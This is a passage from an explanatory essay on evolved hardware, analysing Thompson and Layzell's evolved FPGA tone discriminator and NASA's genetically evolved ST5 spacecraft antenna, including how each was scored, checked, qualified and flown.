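| Evolutionary history | Finds the ancestor in which the behaviour first appeared, before further evolution refined it |
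| Population diversity | Compares the circuit with slightly different relatives that also score well |

An engineer who might later need to analyse the winner of a search has good reason to store the earlier generations too, because the winner's ancestors and relatives are available only if somebody saved them.

### How the circuit measures a pulse

Thompson and Layzell began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate, although they knew this could not fully describe the circuit. The output was always clearly high or low, which suggested that a digital description might fit at least part of it. They drew the logic diagram and divided it into three parts, A, B and C, all of which contained feedback loops.

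The diagram showed that a high input stops the loops in A and B. Some gates have a blocking value, an input that fixes the output whatever the other input is. For an AND gate, that value is 0. When a gate in a loop receives its blocking value from outside, the signal going round the loop can't get past it. In this circuit, a high input sets off a chain of blocking values, and within 20 nanoseconds every gate in A and B has a fixed value, which it keeps until the input goes low again.

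Part C produces the output. While B is static, a selector switch in C feeds C's output back to itself through an even number of inversions, with a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. An even number of inversions leaves the signal unchanged, so the loop can hold either a 0 or a 1. It could oscillate briefly, but it is most stable when it settles at one value.

Tests with single pulses then showed that the circuit was measuring how long the input stayed high. The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. After one short pulse the output went high, and more short pulses left it there. One long pulse brought it back down. The length of the low periods made no difference, as long as the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds on each side of a pulse.

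The circuit times single pulses, although the task did not require it to. Thompson scored it only on continuous square waves, which are high for half of each cycle, or 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Measuring the high half is therefore enough to tell the two tones apart. He had found the output steady at frequencies whose pulses last more than about 310 microseconds or less than about 110. A 1 kHz signal made of 50-microsecond pulses should therefore get the response meant for 10 kHz, an error that a user who knew only the original specification would have no reason to expect.

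The timing of the response was much harder to explain. The output settled at the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, so something in the circuit already depended on the pulse's length by then. The circuit appeared to measure pulses of up to 500 microseconds, yet A and B were static for all but the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse, and the output showed no activity in C.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. They found that power consumption fell to its idle level during a pulse. They also connected many internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity during a pulse.

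One remaining possibility was that extremely short pulses, or glitches, were circulating in the loops and disappearing on the way to the pin. To test this, they designed a detector from two of the chip's cells, built around a flip-flop that a passing glitch would trigger. Any glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds should have triggered it, but the detector found none in any loop.

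### What remained unexplained

Thompson and Layzell also tried to reproduce the circuit's behavior outside the FPGA. They simulated it in PSPICE, a standard circuit simulator, with many different values for the delays and stray capacitances. The simulation confirmed that the loops settle within a few tens of nanoseconds, but the simulated circuit never distinguished long pulses from short ones. They then built the circuit from separate chips containing the same kind of selector switches that the FPGA uses for its gates and matched the relative delays, but this version failed too. Both models had the same logic as the original, so whatever stored the pulse length had to be a physical property of the FPGA that neither model included.

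Thompson and Layzell used the evolutionary record to help narrow down where the effect acted. They went back to the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and afterwards oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its parent always oscillated at the lower of the two. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations had changed only details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell ignored. The ability to tell the tones apart therefore first arose from a change that a logic diagram does not show.

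Part A of the finished circuit oscillates in a similar way when the input goes low. The first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation vary with the length of the pulse, and parts B and C turn that difference into a steady high or low output. This depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C. The grey cells all lie on or directly beside those connections. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in a simulation of this stage, the effect was similar to that of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. This explained why cells with no wired path to the output could still affect it.

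They could not explain how the length of the pulse determined A's starting condition. Their measurements ruled out hidden activity in the loops, including slow patterns produced by two fast oscillations. They also ruled out gates stuck between 0 and 1 and the chip heating itself during the pulse. One guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged while the input was high. That would explain how a circuit with no switching gates could keep time, but they did not claim to have confirmed this.

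More than twenty years later, Whitley and colleagues were still trying to recreate the evolution of the tone discriminator on a newer chip. They wrote that researchers needed a better theoretical understanding of why such circuits depend so strongly on their chip and surroundings. Even if the recreation succeeds, the new discriminator might keep time differently, because its chip has different wiring and much smaller components. Testing the capacitance idea directly would require one of the discontinued XC6216 chips.

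### The argument from the reset

Although they had not found the timing mechanism, Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term faults were "highly unlikely". Their argument rests on what happens each time the input goes high. With the implicit steps written out, it runs as follows:

1. For the circuit's own dynamics to cause a fault after a long period of normal operation, something inside the circuit must carry over from one input cycle to the next.
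2. When the input goes high, the circuit's logic settles into a fixed state within tens of nanoseconds, whatever it was doing before.
3. While either tone is present, the input goes high at least once every millisecond.
4. Therefore no disturbance in the logic can last or grow over many cycles, and a sudden change after hours of normal operation is highly unlikely.

None of these steps depends on how the circuit measures a pulse, so Thompson and Layzell could answer one question about reliability while the central mechanism remained unknown. Similarly, a buyer who doesn't understand the spring inside a stopwatch can still know that setting it to zero before every race prevents an error from carrying over to the next, but the buyer doesn't know whether the watch runs slow.

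The argument also covers some outside disturbances. If a burst of electrical noise upsets the loops in A and B, the next high input stops them again, so the disturbance should last no longer than about one cycle. But a high input does not restore the settings that define the circuit, which are stored in the chip's memory. If noise or radiation changed one of those bits, the chip would contain a different circuit until somebody reloaded the settings.

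The second step is slightly too strong, because one bit survives the reset. Part C keeps its previous output during a pulse, which is why repeated short pulses leave the output high. The surviving bit is probably harmless, since the next clearly long or short pulse sets it correctly whatever its old value was. The third step fails if the input stops changing. If the input stays low, nothing stops A and B from oscillating, and the reset argument no longer applies. Thompson's fitness test had no gaps between tones, so the search had not selected for correct behaviour in silence either.

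A more serious gap concerns the unexplained effect itself. The reset fixes the logic values, but the circuit must store the pulse length in something else, because the logic values don't change during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell could show that the gates return to the same state every cycle, but could not show this directly for a physical quantity they had not identified. In tests, the circuit recognised a pulse after only 200 nanoseconds of low input, which suggests that earlier pulses leave little trace. However, those tests would not have detected a very small residue that built up over days. This evidence makes "highly unlikely" a reasonable judgement, but it is not proof.

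Even a complete version of the argument would cover only faults that arise from the circuit's own dynamics. It would not cover temperature changes or replacement chips, both of which had already affected this circuit in Thompson's tests. It would not cover ageing either. As transistors age, their delays and leakage currents change, which might move the boundary between a long and a short pulse. An engineer could estimate the effect on B and C by varying the delays in the simulation that reproduced their behaviour, but could not estimate the effect on the start of A's oscillation until somebody identifies the physical property behind it. Until then, the only option is to measure the circuit again as it ages.

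The reset was also luck. Thompson's score did not reward it, and Thompson and Layzell say only that the circuit happens to have this property. Another evolved circuit with the same score might have loops that never stop, and the same analysis would give no such reassurance. An engineer who needed the guarantee could require it in advance, for example by accepting only candidates whose loops all stop at some point in every cycle. This would exclude some of the unusual circuits that unconstrained evolution is meant to find, but anyone could check that a circuit met the rule without knowing how it worked.

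### Putting a simpler circuit in charge

Thompson and Layzell also suggest how a critical application could use a circuit that nobody fully understands. Engineers can enclose the circuit in an error-recovery system that resets it to a safe state when signs of failure appear. The recovery system can be much simpler than the circuit, perhaps simple enough for engineers to prove formally that it works. They would then be relying partly on a component that people designed and can check.

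This only works for failures that the simpler system can detect. With the tone discriminator, a monitor could easily detect an output that flickers several times during a single tone. But it could only distinguish a steady, wrong output from a correct one by measuring the input frequency itself, which would make the evolved circuit unnecessary. The approach is more useful for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or where some outputs are plainly unsafe whatever the input.

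Resetting a circuit helps only if the fault is in its temporary state. If the chip is too hot, the circuit will restart at the same temperature and produce the same error. For the tone discriminator, an external reset would add little protection while a tone is present, because the input already resets most of the circuit every cycle. The recovery system would need another response to heat or ageing, such as switching to a conventional backup circuit. Thompson and Layzell note that such a system becomes easier to build as engineers learn more about how the circuit inside it can fail, so even a partial analysis helps whoever designs the monitor.

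## How NASA's antenna was evolved in simulation

The engineers who evolved NASA's antenna simulated every candidate in software and built only the best few, whereas Thompson scored every circuit on a real chip.

The antenna was for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small spacecraft to test new technology and measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetosphere. Each spacecraft was about 53 cm across, weighed about 25 kg with fuel and carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath. NASA hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design the antennas by conventional methods. At the same time, a group centred on NASA's Ames Research Center independently evolved its own design. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) describe the process in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

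### What the antenna had to do

| Property | Requirement | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz | Wavelength of about 3.5 cm |
| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz | Wavelength of about 4.2 cm |
| VSWR when transmitting | Below 1.2 | Less than 1 percent of the power reflected |
| VSWR when receiving | Below 1.5 | Less than 4 percent of the power reflected |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic from 40 to 80 degrees off the axis, all the way round | No weaker than an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions |
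| Mass | Under 165 g | |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across | A 6-inch cylinder |

VSWR stands for voltage standing wave ratio. When an antenna is poorly matched to its feed line, part of the signal bounces back and interferes with the outgoing wave, so the voltage along the line has peaks and troughs. The VSWR is the highest voltage divided by the lowest, and a perfect match gives 1.

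Gain describes how strongly an antenna radiates in a particular direction. It is measured here in dBic, which are decibels relative to an ideal circularly polarized antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At 3 dBic, an antenna radiates about twice as much power in that direction as the ideal antenna would, and at −3 dBic about half as much. The electric field of a circularly polarized wave rotates as the wave travels. This suits a spinning spacecraft because the signal does not fade as the antenna turns.

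Lohn and colleagues say the combination of a wide circularly polarized beam and a wide range of frequencies made the task difficult. One piece of metal had to work at two frequencies about 16 percent apart.

The mission also issued a "desired" specification, with gains of 2 dBic at 80 degrees and 4 dBic at 90 degrees, and the contractor designed for these figures. Mission managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to them, even if it did not strictly meet the requirement in the table.

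### Two ways to describe a bent wire

Before the search began, the team chose the antenna's general form, a monopole (a wire antenna that stands on a conducting surface) with four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from its neighbour. They based this choice on experience. Linden had already combined a genetic algorithm with an antenna simulator to produce unusual wire designs in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* (1997).

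Because the arms were identical, the program only had to search for the shape of one, then make three copies and rotate them into place. The team used two genetic algorithms, which represented an arm in different ways.

The coordinate algorithm stored the position of each bend. An arm with four straight segments needs 12 numbers, three for the end of each segment. The algorithm kept a population of 50, carried half of it over to the next generation and mutated values by small random amounts. It stopped after 100 generations, or earlier if the scores stopped improving. A full run tried about 2,500 designs, with 25 new antennas per generation.

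The branching algorithm represented the arm as a small program for building it, and used a population of 200. The programs resembled those in LOGO, a teaching language in which children steer a drawing "turtle" around a screen. They had four commands: "forward" adds a straight wire of a given length and radius, and three "rotate" commands change the direction by turning it about the x, y or z axis. Construction starts at the top of a feed wire that rises 0.4 cm from the spacecraft. If the program turns 30 degrees away from vertical and then goes forward 1 cm, the new wire ends 0.5 cm to the side and about 0.87 cm higher up. The program can also split in two, with both parts continuing from the same point to form a forked arm.

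The winning program from the branching algorithm produced the antenna ST5-3-10, whose arm has only one branch. The program is much longer than that shape needs. Two rotations are enough to set the angle between two wires, but Lohn and colleagues found sequences of up to a dozen. An engineer can read the program to see how each wire got its direction, but won't find a reason for that direction.

The coordinate algorithm's best antenna, ST5-4W-03, had no branches. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) reports that it performed very similarly to the branched antenna when both were built. More than one shape could meet the requirements, which is one more reason not to look for a purpose behind each bend.

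### How the score worked

The branching algorithm multiplied three numbers and tried to make the product as small as possible:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first number is the product of an adjusted transmit VSWR and an adjusted receive VSWR. If the measured value is above 1.15 for transmit or 1.25 for receive, the formula adds twice the excess to it. The formula leaves values between 1.1 and that threshold unchanged. Values below 1.1 count as 1.1, because further improvement would bring little benefit.

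The other two numbers depend on the gain in about 800 directions, at 5-degree intervals from 40 to 90 degrees off the axis and all the way round:

gain = 1 + 0.1 × (sum of 0.5 − g over all directions where the gain g is below 0.5 dBic)

outlier = 1 + 0.1 × (number of directions where g is below 0.01 dBic)

Suppose a candidate has a transmit VSWR of 1.18 and a receive VSWR of 1.30. The adjusted values are 1.18 + 2 × 0.03 = 1.24 and 1.30 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.40, and their product is 1.736. Its gain is 0.2 dBic in ten directions and above 0.5 in the rest. Each of the ten is 0.3 short of 0.5, so the gain term is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. No direction has a gain below 0.01, so the outlier term is 1. The score is 1.736 × 1.3 × 1, or about 2.26.

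If one of the ten weak directions drops to −0.5 dBic, its shortfall grows from 0.3 to 1.0. The gain term becomes 1.37 and the outlier term becomes 1.1. This change in one direction out of 800 raises the score to about 2.62, which is 16 percent worse.

The lowest possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The first candidate in the example scores much higher, although it meets every electrical requirement in the table. Another antenna could get a lower, and therefore better, score and still fail a requirement. If both its VSWRs were 1.1 and its gain were above 0.5 dBic in every direction except one, 60 degrees off the axis, where it was −0.5 dBic, its score would be 1.21 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.46. The score only guides the search, so somebody still has to check the winner against each requirement.

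The coordinate algorithm used a simpler score. For each direction between 40 and 80 degrees with a gain below 3 dBic, it squared the shortfall, then added up the squares for both frequencies. A direction at 2 dBic added 1 to the total, and a direction at 0 dBic added 9. The score did not include VSWR, so the search did not select for a good match between the antenna and its feed line. Engineers can often correct a poor match afterwards with extra parts at the feed, but this takes more work to design and build.

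### Margins for errors in the model and the workshop

Lohn and colleagues expected some difference between the simulated antenna and the real one, and they allowed for it in two ways.

The NASA team set the target gain at 0.5 dBic, although the requirement was 0 dBic. If the simulator overstated the gain in some direction by up to half a decibel, or about 12 percent in power, an antenna that reached the target would still comply. This kind of margin matters more in a search than for a single hand-drawn design, because when a program compares thousands of candidates on slightly inaccurate scores, the winner is more likely than the average candidate to have errors that raised its score.

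The branching algorithm also scored each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept only the worst result. Suppose three copies of one design score 1.5, 1.6 and 2.4, and all three copies of another score 1.9. The first design has the better (lower) average, but the second wins because a workshop might build the copy that scores 2.4. Thompson and Layzell also counted only the worst result, but they tested on four real chips rather than varying numbers in a model.

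Antennas evolved with this simulated manufacturing noise also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies. A likely reason is that an antenna's behaviour depends on its size relative to the wavelength, so one that tolerates small errors in its shape should also tolerate small changes in frequency.

The protection covered only the errors that the team thought to simulate. Lohn and colleagues list errors in joint angles and wire radii but not, for example, errors in wire length or extra solder where an arm forks. In a later NASA paper, Linden, Hornby and colleagues wrote that they had found it difficult to make branching antennas to the required precision.

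### Why an antenna simulator can be trusted

The team scored every candidate with version 4 of the Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC4), a program for wire antennas that came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Programs of this kind work as follows:

1. They divide the wires into short segments, each with an unknown current.
2. For each pair of segments, they calculate the electric field that a current in one would produce at the other.
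3. They use the fact that the field along a good conductor must be almost zero, except where the transmitter applies its voltage. This gives one equation for each segment, so 100 segments give 100 equations with 100 unknowns.
4. They solve the equations for the currents. The current at the feed determines the VSWR, and the combined radiation from all the segments gives the gain in each direction.

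The simulation is based on Maxwell's equations, which physicists have tested since the nineteenth century. Linden (1997), writing with Altshuler, explains that antenna engineers already used an equation or a simulator to find the currents in the wires, then improved the design using intuition, experience or simplified formulas. The genetic algorithm replaced that last step and left the physics unchanged. A reviewer who accepts NEC4's results for a conventional wire antenna has little reason to reject them for an evolved one, provided its wires stay within the program's limits. For example, programs of this type assume thin wires and become less accurate when wires almost touch.

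A wire antenna is also much simpler than Thompson's circuit. It has no transistors, memory or feedback loops, so it cannot behave normally for hours and then switch to a different pattern. Nobody identified the effect that made the simulated tone discriminator fail, but the main sources of error in an antenna model are known. Engineers can usually estimate how large these errors are or use a more detailed model.

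Lohn and colleagues' largest simplification was to replace the spacecraft with an infinite, flat conducting plane under the antenna. The spacecraft was 54.2 cm across, or 13 to 15 wavelengths, and including it in every simulation would have taken too much computing time. An infinite conducting plane acts like a mirror, so the program only has to calculate the antenna and its reflection. SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software* reports that the initial design process took about ten hours.

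A real spacecraft has edges, which scatter radio waves and change the pattern, especially at angles close to the plane of the surface. The team therefore analysed the resulting designs again on a plane with the size and shape of the top of the spacecraft. For the later redesign, it also ran the best candidates through a second simulation program before choosing which to build. These checks had a good chance of exposing any candidate that had scored well only because of a weakness in NEC4 or in the infinite plane, since a different model would probably not have the same weakness.

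In another project, Linden and colleagues evolved an antenna element for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite. Laboratory measurements of the finished element agreed well with the simulation. They expect the method to work in other fields where engineers have simulators that are fast, accurate and capable enough.

### A lower orbit and a second search

The mission changed while ST5-3-10 was being tested for flight. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) explains that a new launch vehicle would put the spacecraft into a much lower orbit than the original, which reached about 35,000 km. The ground station would now sometimes lie close to the antenna's axis, so the mission also required a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's, between 0 and 40 degrees.

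No antenna with four identical arms could meet the requirement. Only the part of each current perpendicular to the antenna's axis contributes to the signal along that axis. The four arms carry equal currents that point in directions 90 degrees apart, so each arm's contribution cancels that of the opposite arm, and the gain along the axis is zero whatever the shape of the arm. Further searching would not have helped, so the engineers had to change the form they had fixed at the start.

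The team chose a single arm and ruled out branches because they had been hard to make. Linden and colleagues describe two changes to the score. The new gain term had a separate target and weight for each angle. From the axis out to 80 degrees, the target was 2 dBic, well above the requirement. If the gain in a direction was between 0 and 2 dBic, the penalty equaled the shortfall from the target, and each decibel below 0 dBic counted three times.

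The directions that mattered most had the largest weights. In the higher frequency band, the weight was 0.4 near the axis, 3 from 40 to 60 degrees, and reached its maximum of 4 at 70 degrees. A gain of −1 dBic has a penalty of 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 before weighting. The weighted penalty is 15 at 60 degrees, where this gain would break the requirement, and 2 at 20 degrees, where it is acceptable.

The other change replaced the outlier term with one for smoothness. The spacecraft spun at about 40 revolutions per minute, so every side of the antenna would face a ground station once every 1.5 seconds, and any unevenness around the axis would make the signal rise and fall. The old antenna's symmetry made its pattern repeat four times per turn, but a single bent wire lacks that symmetry. The new term took the standard deviation of the gain around the axis at each angle and summed these with the same weights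 as before.

Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, report that the team evolved a new set of antennas in less than a month. If the computing again took only hours, most of that month probably went to human work, such as choosing the new form, adjusting the weights and making a prototype. The resulting design, ST5-33-142-7, is the one that flew.

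The redesign also provided part of a conventional design rationale. A reviewer can trace the single arm, the lack of branches and the even pattern to a requirement or a practical limit, but can't do the same for the angle of a particular bend.

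## How the antenna was tested, approved and flown

The team tested the prototypes of its first two designs, the branched ST5-3-10 and the unbranched ST5-4W-03, as engineers would test any other antenna.

### The first prototype in the chamber

The team tested ST5-3-10 in an anechoic chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed the mission. The chamber's walls absorb radio waves, so the receiver picks up almost only the signal that travels straight from the antenna. In a typical test, a motor turns the antenna in small steps while the receiver records the signal strength. Engineers then compare the readings with those from a reference antenna of known gain. A separate measurement at the feed gives the VSWR.

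Lohn and colleagues called ST5-3-10 "100% compliant" with the mission's performance requirements and said the chamber test had confirmed this. But the VSWR they measured was slightly above the specification. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would bring the values within the limits.

Their explanation is plausible. Suppose an antenna has a true VSWR of 1.15, and a connector on the test cable adds a reflection equivalent to a VSWR of 1.05. The two reflections can reinforce or partly cancel each other, depending on the length of cable between them. The instrument could show anything from about 1.10 to 1.21, so an antenna that meets the transmit limit of 1.2 could appear to fail it. The same effect could make a faulty antenna appear to pass.

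Lohn and colleagues offered only a prediction, although repeating the measurement with better-matched equipment would have settled the question. They also wrote that the flight antenna might use a simple length of transmission line to improve the match, or small changes at the feed point. This suggests they thought the antenna itself might need some adjustment.

An antenna reflects about 0.8 percent of the power at a VSWR of 1.2 and about 1.7 percent at 1.3, a difference that would hardly affect a radio link. It was therefore reasonable to continue, and ST5-3-10 went on to flight-qualification testing. However, "100% compliant" described what the team expected of the antenna as well as what the team had measured.

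### Comparing it with the contractor's helix

The contractor's antenna, a four-wire design called a quadrifilar helix, also missed the strict gain pattern, though it followed the "desired" figures. The mission's managers accepted it anyway. The contractor had tuned it for high gain between 75 and 90 degrees off the axis at the transmit frequency, which made it somewhat worse in other directions.

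The helix was conventionally designed, but managers still had to decide whether they could tolerate its missing a written requirement. They could make that decision because they knew what the requirement was for. An antenna's gain pattern affects how much data a spacecraft can send from each position in its orbit, and a mission can accept a weaker signal in one direction to get a stronger one in another. Managers could make the same kind of decision about an evolved antenna, because that decision depends on the measured pattern and not on the reasons for the antenna's shape.

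In their 2004 entry for an award for human-competitive results, Lohn, Hornby and Linden, who developed the evolved antenna, wrote that it met the mission requirements and that the contractor's helix did not. They applied the gain requirement strictly to the helix, whereas the team's 2003 paper had excused the high VSWR of its own prototype.

Their overall verdict also changed. The abstract in the award entry describes both evolved prototypes as "comparable in performance" to the helix, but in the abstract of their 2011 journal paper, Hornby, Lohn and Linden wrote that both had outperformed it. Either description could be fair, depending on which aspects of performance are compared. The helix was built to be strong close to the plane of the spacecraft's surface, while ST5-3-10 had a more even pattern over a wider range of angles.

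Unlike the helix, the evolved antenna, ST5-3-10, did not need a matching network or a phasing circuit, extra electronics that adjust the signal on its way to the wires. Lohn and colleagues estimated that designing and building a first prototype took three person-months for ST5-3-10 and five for the helix. However, the evolved antenna's branches were difficult to make precisely.

### From weakly connected backup to working antenna

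At first the mission planned to use an evolved antenna only as a backup and technology demonstration, on one or two of its three spacecraft, according to *Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004). The evolved antenna would have received between a tenth and a hundredth as much signal power as the main antenna, the helix. Carlisle was the mission's deputy project manager, Webb its systems engineer and Slavin its project scientist.

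The move to a lower orbit overturned this plan. NASA headquarters approved the new mission design in March 2004, two years after the main design review, when much of the hardware was already being built. The new orbit ranged from 300 to 4,500 km in altitude. Its highest point, where contact with the ground lasts longest, would be over the southern hemisphere for most of the mission. The ground station with the best view was at McMurdo in Antarctica.

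McMurdo's dish is 10 metres across, whereas the mission had planned to use 34-metre dishes from NASA's Deep Space Network. Collecting area grows with the square of the diameter, so the smaller dish picks up about one-twelfth as much of the same signal. Carlisle and colleagues found that the helix still had a large margin with the Deep Space Network but would not perform acceptably with McMurdo. The helix's gain also dipped sharply along its axis, which made it less suitable for a polar orbit.

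Nobody had yet built the flight versions of the evolved antenna, and the team could redesign it quickly, so the project decided to optimize it for the new orbit, put it on all three spacecraft, and split the power equally between it and the helix. The 1.5-watt amplifier would give each antenna about 0.75 watts before losses in the cables and splitter.

Carlisle and colleagues justify choosing the antenna by citing its higher and more uniform gain, its efficiency and its simple construction, as well as the time available. They mention the genetic algorithm and compare the antenna to a small tree made from a bent paper clip. They do not discuss the lack of a reason for each bend as a risk.

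In the final arrangement, every spacecraft carried one antenna of each type. *Space Technology 5*, Carlisle and Webb's 2007 paper on the mission's results, places the helix on the south-facing side and the evolved antenna on the north-facing side. A spacecraft high above the South Pole has the Earth to its north, so the evolved antenna would have faced the McMurdo station in Antarctica during the long southern passes. The project planned to use McMurdo mainly for downloading data, so a large share of the data was probably sent through the evolved antenna.

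The helix was only a partial fallback. If the evolved antenna on one spacecraft had failed, the helix could probably have kept some contact through the Deep Space Network when one of the larger dishes was in view. By the project's own assessment, it could not have replaced the link to McMurdo. The spacecraft could survive for weeks without ground contact, so controllers would have had time to arrange something else. Having three spacecraft protected the mission against a bad solder joint on one, but not against a flaw in the evolved design, which all three shared.

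### Qualification and approval

The redesign produced two new antennas, and the team built and tested a prototype of each. Linden and his co-authors reported that both performed acceptably against the new specification. According to a NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the mission approved one of the two, and engineers built flight-qualified versions and installed them on the spacecraft. Linden, Hornby and colleagues write that tests in Goddard's chamber confirmed that the chosen design, ST5-33-142-7, met the requirements. Neither account identifies who approved the design or what evidence they asked for beyond those requirements.

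The antenna also had to survive the launch and work in space. Carlisle and Webb write that the project ran a full qualification and acceptance programme for every component, and that components reached the assembly team fully qualified. The assembled spacecraft then went through another series of tests:

- random vibration and shock
- heat and cold in a vacuum
- electromagnetic interference and compatibility
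- mass properties, such as weight and balance
- magnetism

Vibration and shock can bend a thin wire or crack the joint at its base. An engineer can test for this damage by measuring the antenna before and after shaking it.

Temperature is less of a threat to the antenna than it was to Thompson's circuit. If the antenna wire were copper, a change of 100 °C would alter its length by about 0.17 percent. Its best operating frequencies would shift by about the same proportion, or 14 MHz at the transmit frequency of 8,470 MHz. An engineer can calculate this shift for a wire of any shape and then check it in a thermal chamber.

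The magnetic tests checked a requirement that the fitness function did not include. Each spacecraft carried a sensitive magnetometer, so the project allowed only non-magnetic materials and parts. Before assembly, technicians demagnetized every component and recorded its magnetic signature. The search had chosen only the shape of the wire, so people had to meet this requirement by choosing the materials.

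Carlisle and Webb name the environmental tests but do not publish their levels, such as the vibration spectrum, temperature range or number of thermal cycles. Their paper draws on a longer validation report that is export-controlled and available only to US persons who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The mission's papers therefore show that the antenna went through a qualification programme, but not how severe the programme was or how much margin the antenna had.

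The three spacecraft may also have been tested differently. In December 2004 Carlisle and colleagues wrote that the first spacecraft was already assembled without its evolved antenna, which engineers planned to add later in the test sequence. The second and third were to carry theirs through all the environmental tests. If the work followed this plan, the first spacecraft's antenna missed some of those tests, and confidence in it rested more on the component tests and on its having the same design as the other two.

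### What the efficiency figures mean

Linden and colleagues also report measurements of pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Testing in pairs makes sense because the two antennas transmit the same signal from opposite sides of the spacecraft, and its body affects the combined pattern. These measurements are the most striking in the team's case for its antenna.

| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency | Did this combination fly? |
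|---|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% | No |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% | Yes |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% | No |

Efficiency normally means the share of the power fed to an antenna that leaves it as radio waves. The rest turns into heat in the wires and circuits or, under some definitions, reflects back towards the transmitter. One watt of input produces 0.38 watts of radio waves at 38 percent efficiency and 0.80 watts at 80 percent, about 2.1 times as much. That is a substantial power saving on a small spacecraft with a 25-watt solar array.

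Part of the reason the evolved antenna is more efficient than the helix is well understood. Webb, Carlisle and Slavin, in *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission*, report an efficiency of more than 90 percent for the evolved antenna and explain that it needs no matching network. Its wire connects directly to the feed connector above a plain aluminium plate, whereas the helix's signal first passes through a printed circuit and small components, where some of the power can turn into heat. An engineer can therefore explain most of the gain in efficiency without explaining any particular bend in the wire, although the evolved shape makes the network unnecessary.

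Linden and colleagues don't say which evolved design the figures belong to. The accompanying plot shows a helix paired with an antenna called ST5-104.33, which is neither ST5-3-10, the best design for the original orbit, nor ST5-33-142-7, the design that flew. The 80 percent figure therefore describes the type of combination on the spacecraft, but not necessarily the same evolved antenna.

The efficiency figures also don't match a simple average. If two helices radiate 38 percent of the power and two evolved antennas radiate 93 percent, a mixed pair sharing the power equally should radiate about 66 percent. To reach 80 percent, the evolved antenna would need to receive about 76 percent of the power. Webb and colleagues write that both antennas on the real spacecraft had equal connections to the transmitter. The mock-up may have split the power unequally, the tests may have used different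 evolved designs, or the team may have calculated efficiency in another way. The mission's figure of over 90 percent supports the claim that the evolved antenna wasted less power than the helix, but 80 percent is only a rough guide to what the spacecraft achieved.

### A hundred days in orbit

A Pegasus XL rocket carried the three spacecraft into orbit on 22 March 2006. They completed their planned 90-day mission, and controllers finished decommissioning them on 30 June. Linden and colleagues describe the antenna as the first computer-evolved hardware in space and the first computer-evolved antenna deployed for any application.

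Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas "were used extensively throughout the mission, and performed very well". They give no signal strengths or error rates from orbit, and no comparison with the chamber measurements.

They are more specific about several other new components. An experimental low-voltage encoding chip processed about 330 million frames of data without a bit error. Two of the miniature thrusters fired more than 6,000 pulses each. The dampers stopped the spacecraft's wobble within 60 minutes, as ground tests had predicted. A comparable result for the antenna would plot the signal strength received at McMurdo against the strength predicted for each angle and distance. Without that comparison, the flight shows that the link was good enough for the mission to succeed, but not whether the antenna's gain in orbit matched its gain in the chamber.

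The flight is still useful evidence that the antennas worked. They survived the launch, and the mission returned enough data to measure, for the first time, the magnetic field around the electric currents that accompany the aurora at several points simultaneously. A serious antenna fault would probably have reduced the flow of data from McMurdo, and the project would have noticed. A loss of one or two decibels in some directions might have gone unnoticed, because missions normally plan their radio links with some margin.

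The weight the praise deserves depends partly on who wrote it. Most of the detailed claims about the antenna come from the people who evolved it. The measurements took place in Goddard's chamber rather than at Ames, where the group was based, but two Goddard engineers co-wrote the 2003 paper. New Mexico State University, which had designed the competing helix, later became a partner in developing the evolved antenna. Carlisle and Webb were not closely involved in the antenna's development, but they represented a project meant to show that its new technologies worked.

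They do, however, report that the sun sensor produced false pulses in orbit, which forced the team to change its software and limit some manoeuvres. They also report trouble with the experimental coatings that controlled how much heat the spacecraft radiated. Since they disclosed these problems, the absence of any reported fault in the evolved antenna is some evidence that it worked, even though they publish no measurements of it.

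The mission was also unusually well suited to a new kind of component. NASA created Space Technology 5 to try out technologies that later missions might use, and Lohn and colleagues pointed out that flying an evolved antenna would serve that goal. A conventional mission would have had less reason to choose an antenna with no flight history when it already had an acceptable one.

Even on this mission, the project gave some new technologies less responsibility than others. It flew the heat-control coatings as separate experiments, isolated from the rest of the spacecraft so that their problems could not endanger the mission. The first plan for the evolved antenna was similarly cautious, giving it a weak connection and limited use. The redesign made the antenna part of the main communications system because the helix no longer suited the ground station. By then the team had built and tested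 a prototype, and it could measure the new one before anyone had to depend on it.

### Another antenna, with more checks

The team next worked on the antenna element for the TDRS-C satellite, which would carry an array of 46 copies. The specification required each element to radiate strongly in one direction, with a gain of more than 15 dBic straight ahead (about 32 times the power density of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions) and more than 10 dBic at 20 degrees to the side.

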